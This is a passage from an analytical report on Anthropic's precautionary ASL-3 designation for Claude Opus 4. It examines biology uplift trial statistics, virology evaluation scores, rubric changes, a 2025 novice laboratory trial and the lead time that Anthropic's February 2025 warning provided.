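There are still reasons not to treat this one score as proof. Opus 4 scored 0.720 on the other task, in the middle zone that calls for further evaluation. Its improvement on the first task came mainly from the genetic sequence design component and less from the laboratory protocols.

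The scoring also overstates the model's ability. Anthropic labels the 0.83 a "max of 5" score, presumably meaning the best of five attempts. An attacker would not necessarily know which of the five answers was best. For this reason, Anthropic considered the average more realistic on a different biology test, where Opus 4 averaged 0.45 but scored 0.81 when the best of 30 attempts counted. The same reasoning would make the 0.83 less alarming, although Anthropic presumably had this scoring in mind when it chose the 80% threshold.

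The question sets contributed less to the decision. Opus 4 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Virology Capabilities Test, but that test was already saturated. On LAB-Bench, it matched or exceeded human performance on protocols, sequences and cloning, and it stayed below the formal threshold only because it read scientific figures poorly.

Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of the 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and below the threshold of 27. This was the clearest evidence in favour of ASL-2, but Anthropic considered the test unreliable, so it could not rely heavily on the result to show that the model didn't need ASL-3. SecureBio also tested whether the models could design DNA fragments that evade the screening used by gene synthesis companies, and no model completed the whole task.

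Deloitte's red-teamers were more worried than they had been in February. They found substantially increased risk at certain steps towards acquiring a weapon, although the model still did badly at other important steps. Several of Anthropic's outside partners said Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Anthropic does not explain whether they meant better knowledge, better use of tools or something else.

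The red-teamers also found critical errors that would have prevented success "for many actors". The threat does not come from the average user, so a model can still increase the risk if the errors would stop most attackers but not the most capable ones.

### Why was a ratio of 2.53 not low enough?

Anthropic had written that an uplift ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was within that limit, but Anthropic described the result as "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3.

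The ratio is very uncertain, which is one good reason for caution. Anthropic gives the averages as 25% ± 13 for the control group and 63% ± 13 for people with Opus 4. As in February, it does not explain whether the ± figures are standard errors of the mean (the uncertainty of each average) or standard deviations (the spread of individual scores).

If they are errors of the mean, the control group's average is uncertain by 52% of its value (13 divided by 25) and the Opus 4 average by 21% (13 divided by 63). The usual way to combine two such errors is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 56%, or 1.4 either way on a ratio of about 2.5.

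If they are standard deviations, the averages are more reliable. With nine people in each group, each average has an error of 13 divided by the square root of 9, or 4.3 points. The relative errors are then 17% and 7%, which combine to 19%, or about 0.5 either way.

| What the ± 13 measures | Error of each average | Error of the ratio | Range of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the mean | 13 points | 1.4 | 1.1 to 3.9 |
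| Standard deviation, nine people per group | 4.3 points | 0.5 | 2.1 to 3.0 |

Both ranges include 2.8. The narrower one covers one standard error, and doubling it to get roughly 95% confidence would widen it to between 1.6 and 3.5. The calculation is approximate and probably puts the upper ends too low, because a small change in a low control score changes the ratio a lot. For example, if the control group's true average were 12%, a score of 63% would give a ratio of more than 5.

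Even if the figures are standard deviations, there is roughly a 30% chance that the true ratio is above 2.8, assuming the errors follow a bell curve and nothing else is known about the model. That is a high chance of being wrong about whether the model crosses a threshold for helping people build biological weapons.

The system card contains only a hint about which interpretation is right. In an earlier section, on how often the models respond harmlessly to clearly harmful requests, Anthropic calls similar figures a "margin of error". This favours the first interpretation and the wider range. But those results come from tens of thousands of prompts, while the biology results come from groups of nine people, so the biology figures may follow a different convention.

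The trial is much better evidence that Opus 4 helped than of how much it helped. The 38-point difference is large compared with the error in the averages, particularly if the ± 13 is a standard deviation. In the September post, Anthropic contrasted the result with a similar 2023 experiment that found no statistically significant difference between plans written with a language model and plans written with the internet alone.

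Anthropic did not publish a calculation like the one above or name statistical uncertainty as its reason. Another reason comes from its policy, under which even an exact ratio just inside the limit may not put a model "sufficiently" far below the threshold. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model gave no help. Opus 4 was 85% of the way from there to the limit, and Sonnet 4 was about 39% of the way.

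Anthropic never said how far below its published limit of 2.8 it wanted a model's ratio to be. In February it accepted a ratio of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in May it did not accept 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. Outsiders can conclude that 2.8 was not the actual cutoff, but they can't tell what the cutoff was. Using a stricter cutoff than the published one is better than ignoring a limit that a model has exceeded, but it makes the published limit much less useful for predicting the next decision.

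One could also argue that Anthropic was too cautious. The company considered the limit of 2.8 conservative for a written trial, so a result of 2.53 on paper might translate to much less in a laboratory, and the model could have passed. This argument depends on how much a lack of practical skill would hold someone back.

Anthropic had a little evidence on that question. In 2024 it ran a small laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The people with Claude did no better, but everyone did surprisingly well, which led Anthropic to suspect that practical skill might be less of an obstacle than many experts believed. The trial was too small to settle the question, and making a weapon is much harder than following a basic protocol. Still, the result gave Anthropic some reason not to rely on lack of laboratory experience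 to stop an attacker.

Opus 4 also exceeded the rule-in threshold on one virology task, and the red-teamers found substantially more risk at some steps. Together with the ratio of 2.53, these results make a stronger case for ASL-3 than the uplift trial does alone. If the other tests had all been reassuring, Anthropic could perhaps have accepted the ratio or repeated the trial with larger groups.

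### Why did Sonnet 4 stay under ASL-2?

Anthropic's case for treating Sonnet 4 differently from Opus 4 was less clear-cut than the outcome suggests. Sonnet 4 also outscored the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, and it beat the experts on the same number of weapons questions as Opus 4. It scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the long virology tasks, where scores below 0.5 would have ruled the risk out.

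Anthropic correctly wrote that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold" on those tasks, but both scores are in the middle zone, where a score is not low enough to clear a model. In its report on the new safeguards, Anthropic went further, writing that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern". That claim is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.635 against a threshold of 0.80.

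The gap between the models on the second virology task may also be smaller than it looks. Anthropic calls these "pass@5" scores, which usually means the chance of at least one success in five attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, Opus 4's score of 0.720 would correspond to about 22% per attempt, and Sonnet 4's 0.635 to about 18%. The models differ much more clearly on the first task.

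The case for ASL-2 therefore depended mainly on the uplift trial and the red-teaming. Deloitte found that Sonnet 4 performed about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly worse than Opus 4. In the trial, people with Sonnet 4 would have had to score 28 points higher on average to reach a ratio of 2.8. If the published spreads are standard deviations, there is a one or two percent chance that Sonnet 4's true ratio is above 2.8. If they are standard errors of the mean, the result is less decisive because the upper end of the range is close to 2.8.

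Another weakness of the trial was that participants used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released model. Anthropic therefore did not measure how much the released model helps people. It called the results "initial" and planned more tests, but did not expect them to change its decision. This was reasonable, since the released model would have had to be far more helpful than the snapshot to reach the limit.

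*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 post by Zach Stein-Perlman, argues that companies usually do not explain why their results, which often look strong, show that a model is safe. This broader criticism fits Sonnet 4 better than Opus 4. Anthropic had to show that Sonnet 4, but not Opus 4, was safe enough for ASL-2, and it left readers to work out why two scores in the middle zone did not matter.

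The decision was probably still right. Sonnet 4 did worse than Opus 4 on every test that distinguished them, and the people who had spent days questioning it did not think it increased the risk. But the evidence that Sonnet 4 was less dangerous than Opus 4 is stronger than the evidence that it was far below the threshold.

### What did Anthropic decide about Opus 4?

Anthropic called the use of ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 a "precautionary, provisional action". The company had not determined that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, and further testing could change the decision.

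Anthropic's wording on whether Opus 4 required ASL-3 is confusing. The system card's chapter on the RSP tests opens by listing ASL-3 among the safeguards "required" for the model, but Anthropic wrote in its report on the safeguards that it had not determined whether the standard was required. The first statement seems to be about what the policy demanded while Anthropic was undecided, and the second about whether the model's actual capabilities made the safeguards necessary.

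Anthropic explained that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model approaches a threshold. Because the company had prepared the safeguards early, it could release Claude Opus 4 and continue testing, instead of having to finish that work first or hold the model back. The precautionary designation was therefore convenient for Anthropic as well as cautious.

Anthropic also left open a return to ASL-2, saying it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* considered this outcome likely and argued that it should not embarrass the company, because an organisation that adopts enough security will sometimes adopt more than it turns out to need.

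Anthropic was firmer about ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic said that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards, using three further kinds of biology test:

- On questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.41. Anthropic treated this as weak evidence that the model had not become much more capable.
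- On six computational biology tasks, all the models scored clearly below the rule-out bar on four. Many answers to the other two were above the lower threshold, though the models could sometimes find an answer in the literature instead of working it out.
- A specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned the model for two days and found it about as capable as a helpful-only version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

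This evidence is weaker than a reader might expect from the phrase "ruled out". Anthropic said that the creative questions could not support a strong conclusion, and the red-teaming depended on one person's judgement. Anthropic also called its ideas about ASL-4 threats preliminary. But ASL-4 concerns helping people who already have expertise and resources, which is much harder than helping a novice. The tests also showed little improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had considered far below ASL-4.

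### How did Anthropic explain the decision in public?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision in Billy Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, published on the day of the release. He said the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but felt it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". When the risk was unclear, he said, Anthropic wanted to err on the side of caution. He also confirmed that Anthropic could return the model to ASL-2 if further testing allowed.

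Kaplan said that most things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had killed millions. This is a better argument for the decision than any single test score. Using ASL-3 safeguards unnecessarily would take some extra computing and block some questions from legitimate scientists, while wrongly leaving them out could lead to a pandemic. Even a small chance that the model had crossed the threshold could therefore justify the safeguards.

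Kaplan sounded more alarmed elsewhere in the interview. He told Perrigo that, according to the company's modelling, it might be possible for someone to make a virus like the one that causes COVID with the model's help. In the published trial, nobody had even managed to write a workable plan. His statement is compatible with that result, because he said only that it might be possible, and a small trial can miss rare successes. But Anthropic has not published its modelling, so outsiders cannot check the basis for his statement.

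Epoch AI noted that AI companies have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result brings extra restrictions. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* pointed to an opposite incentive, because saying that a model needs stronger safeguards advertises it as very capable. Neither incentive shows that Anthropic's decision was wrong. The restrictions were real, and the scores Anthropic based its decision on did rise.

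Epoch AI, an outside organisation, reached a similar conclusion. It found that tests like these were not strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to make biological weapons, and it criticised Anthropic for not explaining where its uplift thresholds came from and for not publishing the rubric. But it considered Anthropic "largely justified" in activating the ASL-3 protections, because the tests showed that the risk was plausible and could not rule it out.

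More than three months after the release, Anthropic still described the decision as precautionary. It had neither announced that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold nor returned the model to ASL-2, and only the Opus 4 family had the new classifiers.

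## Was the warning accurate?

Anthropic's forecast came true after 87 days, when it released its next top model, Claude Opus 4, under ASL-3 safeguards. Some readers, such as Peter Wildeford, had taken the February 2025 warning as a stronger claim, that the next model would cross the CBRN-3 threshold. When it released Opus 4, Anthropic hadn't determined whether the model had crossed that threshold, and it was still highly uncertain in February 2026.

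Anthropic partly controlled whether the forecast about safeguards came true, since it decided after February to protect its next top model whether or not tests showed this was necessary. A fairer check is whether the case for ASL-2 would have failed anyway. It probably would have, given the virology, uplift and red-teaming results for Opus 4.

Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day as Claude Opus 4, stayed under ASL-2, but most people would have taken "our next model" to mean the most capable one.

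### Which scores rose before the designation?

Most of the results in the table come from the system cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4. The percentage for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, which reviews the dangers of all its models. A dash means that Anthropic did not state the result in its text.

| Test | 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 3.7 Sonnet | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
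|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift ratio, February rubric | Comparable to 3.7 | About 2.1 | – | – |
| Uplift ratio, updated rubric | – | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long-form virology, February version | – | 69.7% | – | – |
| Long-form virology, May task 1 | – | Below 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long-form virology, May task 2 | – | Below 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| VCT (experts: 22.1%) | Comparable to 3.7 | 39.7% | Below 3.7 | Slightly above 3.7 |
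| Weapons questions answered better than experts, out of 33 | 18 | 17 in February, 18 in May | 17 | 17 |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Slightly below 3.7 | Above human level on one | Approaching human level on three | Human level or better on three |
| Expert red-teaming | Sometimes less accurate than 3.7 | Critical errors | Similar to 3.7 | Substantially more risk at some steps |

The biology scores had hardly changed between October 2024 and February 2025. The clearest gains over the next three months were in the uplift trial and the long virology tasks, which both involve long, multi-step work. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4 was better at using tools.

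The scores on the weapons questions stayed flat, so by this measure Opus 4 knew no more about weapons than the earlier models did. It still helped people write much better plans, perhaps because it was better at organising what it knew or at finding what it did not know. Someone who had watched only these scores would have had no warning of the change.

The VCT was already saturated, and Anthropic had also lowered its threshold. In May a model only had to match the experts' average, rather than perform at expert level in every branch of virology.

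Anthropic later wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored higher on the VCT than Opus 4, although its May system card reports the opposite. The statement is in a column for models under ASL-2, so Anthropic probably meant Sonnet 4.

The LAB-Bench results are also hard to reconcile. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better than human experts at planning molecular cloning. According to its later documents, Sonnet 4 did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the cloning tasks but had not reached human level. Both statements can be true only if Anthropic changed the way it ran the test or the human scores it used for comparison.

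In the May system card, Anthropic wrote that its new results "confirmed these trends" from February, meaning better performance in every domain and some uplift in human trials. For biology, this is a fair description of Opus 4 on the longer tests. It fits Sonnet 4 much less well, because Sonnet 4's uplift ratio was only slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and its VCT score was lower.

### Why did Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift ratio fall?

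The ratio was about 2.1 in February, but in May Anthropic reported it as 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. Anthropic does not mention a new trial of the older model, so Deloitte apparently regraded the same plans. A ratio of 1 means no help, so the measured help fell by about half, from 1.1 above that baseline to 0.53.

Anthropic did not publish either rubric or explain the change. It also left out the new average scores, but we can roughly estimate them. The control groups averaged 24% and 27% in February, and a different control group averaged 25% in May under the new rubric. If the February control groups would also have scored about 25% under that rubric, people with Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have averaged about 38%, compared with 50% and 57% originally. The new rubric would then have mainly lowered the scores of plans written with the model's help. This may be because it deducted more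 marks for mistakes that sounded convincing, but this is a guess.

The February warning would have had weaker support if Deloitte had used the new rubric from the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 61% of the way from no help to the limiting ratio of 2.8 under the old rubric, but only about 29% under the new one. Its revised ratio is lower than Sonnet 4's 1.70, and Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3.

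The re-scoring also makes the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 look much larger. The ratio rises from 2.1 to 2.53, or about 20%, if each figure comes from the model's own system card, but from 1.53 to 2.53, or about 65%, if both models are scored under the same rubric.

So Claude 3.7 Sonnet was probably further from the limit in February than Anthropic thought, and the forecast came true because the next model was a much bigger improvement than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been. Anthropic may have had unpublished reasons to expect this, or it may have been somewhat lucky.

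We can't be sure how large the improvement was. The two trials used different participants, and only the description of the May trial mentions Claude's research tools, which may have accounted for some of the gain. The ratio for Opus 4 was itself uncertain.

The re-scoring also affects how we should read the decision on Opus 4. The new rubric lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio by 0.57, about twice the 0.27 gap between Opus 4 and the limit, but Anthropic kept the limit at 2.8. If Opus 4's ratio under the old rubric had been higher in the same proportion as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, it would have been about 3.5. Scores do not rescale that neatly, especially when they are capped at 100%, but Opus 4 might have exceeded the limit under the rubric Anthropic was using when it issued the warning.

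### Did its virology score fall as well?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's long-form virology score was also lower in May than the 69.7% Anthropic had reported in February. Anthropic wrote that performance on both May tasks improved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 and again to Opus 4. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the two tasks, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have scored lower on each.

The test changed between February and May, so the lower scores in May do not show that Anthropic corrected a mistake. By May there were two evaluations instead of one, each for a different biological agent, and Signature Science had joined SecureBio and Deloitte as a partner. The May scores also reflected five attempts at each task, while Anthropic described the February score as using "the most conservative approach" to scoring. In a safety test, that could mean the approach that gave the highest score, so some of the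 fall might come from the change in scoring.

The difference matters most for the first May task. A score below 50% would have ruled out the risk on that task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 55%. In February, its score had been in the upper half of the range where Anthropic could draw no conclusion. On this May task, it was either near the bottom of that range or below it.

The comparison may also slightly favor the new models. For the second task, the Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 scores are the best from several snapshots, and Anthropic does not say the same of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If it tested only one version of the older model, part of the improvement comes from testing more versions of the newer ones. Reporting the best score is a reasonable way to avoid underestimating a model, but it makes the scores poorly suited to measuring a trend.

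These changes make the forecast harder to judge. Anthropic had good reasons to improve its tests, and an outdated rubric would have been worse for the decision on Opus 4. But after it changed the rubric, the virology tasks and the VCT threshold within three months, outsiders could no longer use the February scores as a baseline. Anthropic avoided this problem in the uplift trial by applying the new rubric to the old model, and it could have published the full results.

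### How much can tests like these show?

Critics of the biology tests have focused on the small groups, the use of written plans instead of laboratory work, and the secrecy about the thresholds and the rubric. Epoch AI in particular criticised the secrecy.

Anthropic considers some of these details too sensitive to publish. This is a good reason to withhold the rubric, which presumably describes what a working plan would contain. It is a weaker reason not to explain how it chose the limits of 2.8 and 5, since those numbers are already public and a general explanation seems unlikely to help an attacker.

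Anthropic largely accepts the criticism of written plans. In September 2025 it called such trials "imperfect proxies" for real situations, but argued that they still show that a model could plausibly help a non-expert attacker more than other sources could. In the system cards, Anthropic relies more heavily on the trial, comparing the ratio with a numerical limit and drawing a conclusion about safeguards.

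The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic but not for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. A trial with nine people in each group is weak evidence, but the critics could examine it only because Anthropic had run it and published the averages.

A large laboratory trial would best address the doubts about small groups and written plans, and Anthropic had been helping to fund one.

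### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use language models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet.

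The five tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, molecular cloning and producing a virus. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, compared with 12 hours for the written plans in Anthropic's February trial. They got safety training and a short course on using language models, but no protocols and no help from staff. The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

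Participants could use Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from the first day, alongside models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.1 became available on 18 August, when the trial was almost over. The researchers had the safety classifiers switched off, so the ASL-3 classifiers did not restrict participants. Participants could move freely between the companies' models, so the trial measured what novices gained from the best models of the time and cannot isolate the effect of Opus 4.

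Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference far from statistically significant. More people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, it was significant (79.7% against 62.5%).

So few people finished the core tasks that Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

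Anthropic derived its uplift limits for a "real-world" trial and then applied them to written plans. A laboratory trial is much closer to what those limits were meant for, and even the top of the range, 2.62, is below 2.8, so Anthropic would have counted the risk as acceptable under its own rule. The estimate is also well below the ratio of 2.53 that Opus 4 reached on paper, as critics of written tests would have expected. However, the two ratios measure different things, since the written one compares average marks and the laboratory one compares chances of success.

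One reason not to treat the trial as proof that Opus 4 was below the threshold is that it had too few successes to measure the core tasks well. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete them, but only about a third that many did. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. At such a low success rate, an uplift ratio of 2.8 is roughly a tripling of the odds, so the trial would have missed it about a quarter of the time.

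Averages may also be the wrong measure. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not suitably estimate "worst-case frontier risk", the danger from the most capable users with the best tools. Many participants made limited use of the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to ask what they were looking at. Anthropic based its threshold on an attacker with money and up to a year, who would probably try harder than a student working fixed hours for eight weeks.

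The trial was easier than a real attempt in other ways too. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not require anyone to combine the steps into a single project. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and complete the whole project without this help.

The trial also casts doubt on the question sets, especially the VCT, on which Claude models outscored virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, experts write the questions in tests such as the VCT and LAB-Bench in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. In the trial, models often gave incorrect sequences and materials for the cloning task. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

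The low success rate also supports the worry that Anthropic's own trials were too small to catch a rare success. Nine of the 153 participants (about 6%) completed the core tasks, and at that rate more than half of all groups of nine would include no one who succeeded. However, participants in Anthropic's trials wrote a plan, which is a different task.

The trial makes it less likely that Opus 4 crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, but doesn't rule it out. It also doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake, because the trial had not yet begun when Anthropic had to decide in May 2025.

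### Did Anthropic ever settle the status of Opus 4?

In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, with the non-profit Sentinel Bio, and looked forward to the results. The Forum and Sentinel Bio both funded the trial by Hong and colleagues, so this was almost certainly the same study. The laboratory work had ended two weeks before Anthropic's statement, but the researchers did not publish their results until 18 February 2026.

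Six days later, and exactly a year after the original warning, Anthropic replaced its policy. In the announcement, it admitted that its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. Anthropic gave biology as its example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that it was high.

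Anthropic called the evidence from the laboratory trial ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The complaint is fair, because Anthropic's top model was Claude Opus 4.6 by the time the results came out, and a finding about the models of mid-2025 could not show that it was safe. But the delay matters less for Opus 4, because the trial included it.

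In the Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it still had "significant uncertainty about the level of risk actually posed by Opus 4" and its more advanced models. It concluded that its models under ASL-3 "potentially do meet" the threshold for helping people who have basic training. This is close to what it had said in May 2025, and nine months of further work had not resolved the uncertainty.

The threshold had also changed slightly. The new version covers only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The old CBRN-3 threshold also covered radiological and nuclear weapons and set no minimum level of damage. A firm answer under the new definition would therefore not fully settle whether the February 2025 warning was right about the old one.

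Newer models did exceed more of the published thresholds. The table compares Opus 4's results with the highest scores Anthropic listed for its ASL-3 models in February 2026.

| Test | Threshold | Opus 4 | Highest listed score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.720 | 0.912 (Opus 4.6) |
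| VCT | 22.1% | Above | 48.3% (Opus 4.6) |
| LAB-Bench | Human level on all four parts | Three of four | Four of four (Opus 4.6) |
| Uplift ratio | 2.8 | 2.53 | Not repeated for Opus 4.6 |

The last row matters most for whether these models really help novices. Anthropic did not repeat the uplift trial or the ASL-3 red-teaming for Opus 4.6, and used the May 2025 results for Opus 4 instead. It now saves these expensive tests for models below the frontier, where it has to decide between ASL-2 and ASL-3. Any model at least about as capable as Opus 4 gets the stricter safeguards based on automated tests. Opus 4 thus became the reference point for later decisions, even though Anthropic had never determined whether Opus 4 itself required ASL-3.

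That is a sensible use of a testing budget, because a trial of a top model would not change which safeguards it gets. But it also means Anthropic has mostly stopped collecting evidence that could show whether the stronger reading of its warning was right.

Even the tests Anthropic still runs do not determine a model's ASL level on their own. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 0.76 on the first virology task, far above Sonnet 4's 0.55 and not much below the 0.83 that had increased Anthropic's concern about Opus 4. Anthropic nevertheless kept Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2.

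Experience outside the laboratory is unlikely to settle the question either. Opus 4 has had its classifiers since its release, so the absence of an attack is weak evidence of what people could have done without them. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for the ASL-3 classifiers since May 2025, which was better than its original estimate that one might be available on up to one day in five. The jailbreaks that its bug bounty and outside testers found privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped.

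Outsiders still depend on Anthropic for most of this evidence. GovAI welcomed the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". The new policy requires outside experts to review the reports in some circumstances, but Anthropic says its models in February 2026 did not yet trigger this requirement.

Anthropic also has less reason than before to reach a formal verdict on Opus 4. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) moved the notes on the numbered safety levels to an appendix, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps them there. Another laboratory trial of Opus 4 might give a clearer answer, but someone would have to pay for months of work on a model that Anthropic has already replaced several times.

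## Did the warning give usable lead time?

Nobody has settled whether Claude Opus 4 crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, but the warning could still be useful if it gave people time to prepare. Eighty-seven days passed between Anthropic's warning that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards and the release of Opus 4. That was probably enough time to finish the safeguards but not to build them from scratch, and Anthropic was ready largely because it had started work on them the year before.

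### How long was the lead time?

The lead time depends on which event we count to. Claude Opus 4 was released on 22 May 2025, 87 days after the warning and 64 days after the March post in which Anthropic said its models were getting closer to the threshold.

The ASL-3 designation of Claude Opus 4 came 212 days after the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) on 22 October 2024. Anthropic gave no warning about ASL-3 with that release. But the model already had much of the biological capability that Anthropic reported in February 2025, so better testing of it could have given about 212 days' notice at most.

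Anthropic had a little more time than the public. According to a second-hand account, it held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days after seeing a trial's results. If that is right, it knew about those results at least 97 days before Opus 4 came out.

Anthropic also faced a deadline before the release, because its policy applied as soon as it had a version of Opus 4 that it could not clear. Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model during training but did not date them in the system card, so we have to estimate when that deadline fell.

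The warning probably gave Anthropic between five days and eight weeks of lead time before the first version of Opus 4 it could not clear. Opus 4 was trained on public internet pages as of March 2025, so a snapshot trained on all of that data can't have existed before 1 March, five days after the warning, though a less complete snapshot could have. Under Anthropic's policy, the full tests and the decision should ideally take about a month. If Anthropic took that long, it had a version ready for testing by about 22 April, 57 days after the warning.

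Some of the worrying evidence may have come late in that period. On the long virology task where Opus 4 scored 0.83, the finished version did better than the helpful-only snapshots. Early snapshots may have looked less dangerous on this task. If so, Anthropic had less time to react to its strongest single result.

Nobody can measure how much lead time the warning gave before a model crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, because Anthropic did not determine that Opus 4 had crossed it. The lead time was at most 87 days if Opus 4 did cross it, and longer, perhaps more than a year, if a later model was the first to do so.

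### How much time can a warning save?

Suppose a company needs S days to build a model's safeguards and gets a warning L days before the model is otherwise ready for release. Without the warning, the company starts building when the model is ready, which delays the release by S days. If it starts at the warning instead, the delay is S − L days, or zero if L is at least as long as S. The warning therefore shortens the delay by the smaller of S and L.

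If S is longer than L, the company has a shortfall. It can delay the model, release it with weaker safeguards, or change the standard so that the safeguards it has are enough.

A hypothetical company needs 200 days to build its safeguards and gets 87 days of warning. If it starts from nothing, the warning gives it an 87-day head start, but it still finishes 113 days late. If it has already done 120 days of the work, it needs only 80 more and finishes a week early.

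The warning deserves credit for only part of those 80 days, because the company was already working on the safeguards and would have continued without it. Suppose the company would have needed another 100 days at its old pace, and the warning made it speed up to finish in 80. The warning came 87 days before the release, so without it the model would have waited 13 days for its safeguards. In this example, the warning saved those 13 days.

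The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic. We know L, at least up to the release, but Anthropic has not published how much work remained in February or how fast it would have done that work without the warning.

### Was the warning early and specific enough?

A warning is usable only if it is early and specific enough to direct people's work, and if it leads them to do something they would not have done anyway.

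The simplest argument that the warning gave usable lead time is that Anthropic had the safeguards running when it released Opus 4 and announced no delay. Apparently, 87 days were enough to finish whatever work remained in February.

The time between the February warning and the launch would probably not have been enough for a company that had done no earlier work on the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the safeguards achievable "with sufficient investment and advance planning", without saying how far in advance. Anthropic was already building them when it published its outline 219 days before the launch, and it had been committed to some version of ASL-3 for about 20 months. It presumably did not work at full speed all that time, so neither figure is a good estimate of how long the safeguards take to build. But a company that started in February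 would have had less than three months to do what took Anthropic more than seven.

The sixfold buffer in the 2023 policy would have given almost nine months of warning, closer to the time the safeguards took. But in October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied partly on "rough predictions". A longer warning would have been more useful, but Anthropic did not know how to produce one it could trust.

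Some signs suggest that Anthropic was short of time in May. The limit on outbound data was still preliminary, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic had narrowed its security standard eight days before the release. These signs don't prove a shortage, since a company with another hundred days would also have launched with things left to improve. Anthropic also gave reasons for the narrower standard that had nothing to do with time.

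*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* covers Anthropic's unkept promise to define ASL-4. Anthropic may also have run out of time here, but it had already changed what the levels meant in October 2024, so it may have changed its mind about the promise instead.

The warning gave Anthropic's engineers some information useful for planning. In it, Anthropic named the ASL-3 safeguards, the next model and the CBRN tests, and the policy already described what the safeguards had to achieve, so the engineers knew what kind of protection the company might need.

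The warning was less specific about the threat. It referred to CBRN, which covers four kinds of weapon, and Anthropic decided to concentrate its classifiers on one of them. The tests and the discussions with biosecurity experts must have guided that choice, because the warning didn't single out any of the four. It also gave no date, so nobody outside the company could tell whether they had three months or a year.

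The details of the threat mattered less for the security work, because a thief could attack Anthropic's systems in the same ways whether the model was dangerous because of biology or something else. Anthropic considered six main ways, including stealing employees' devices, tampering with the software it depends on, and breaking into its offices. The security team mainly needed to know when the controls had to be ready, and the warning did not include that.

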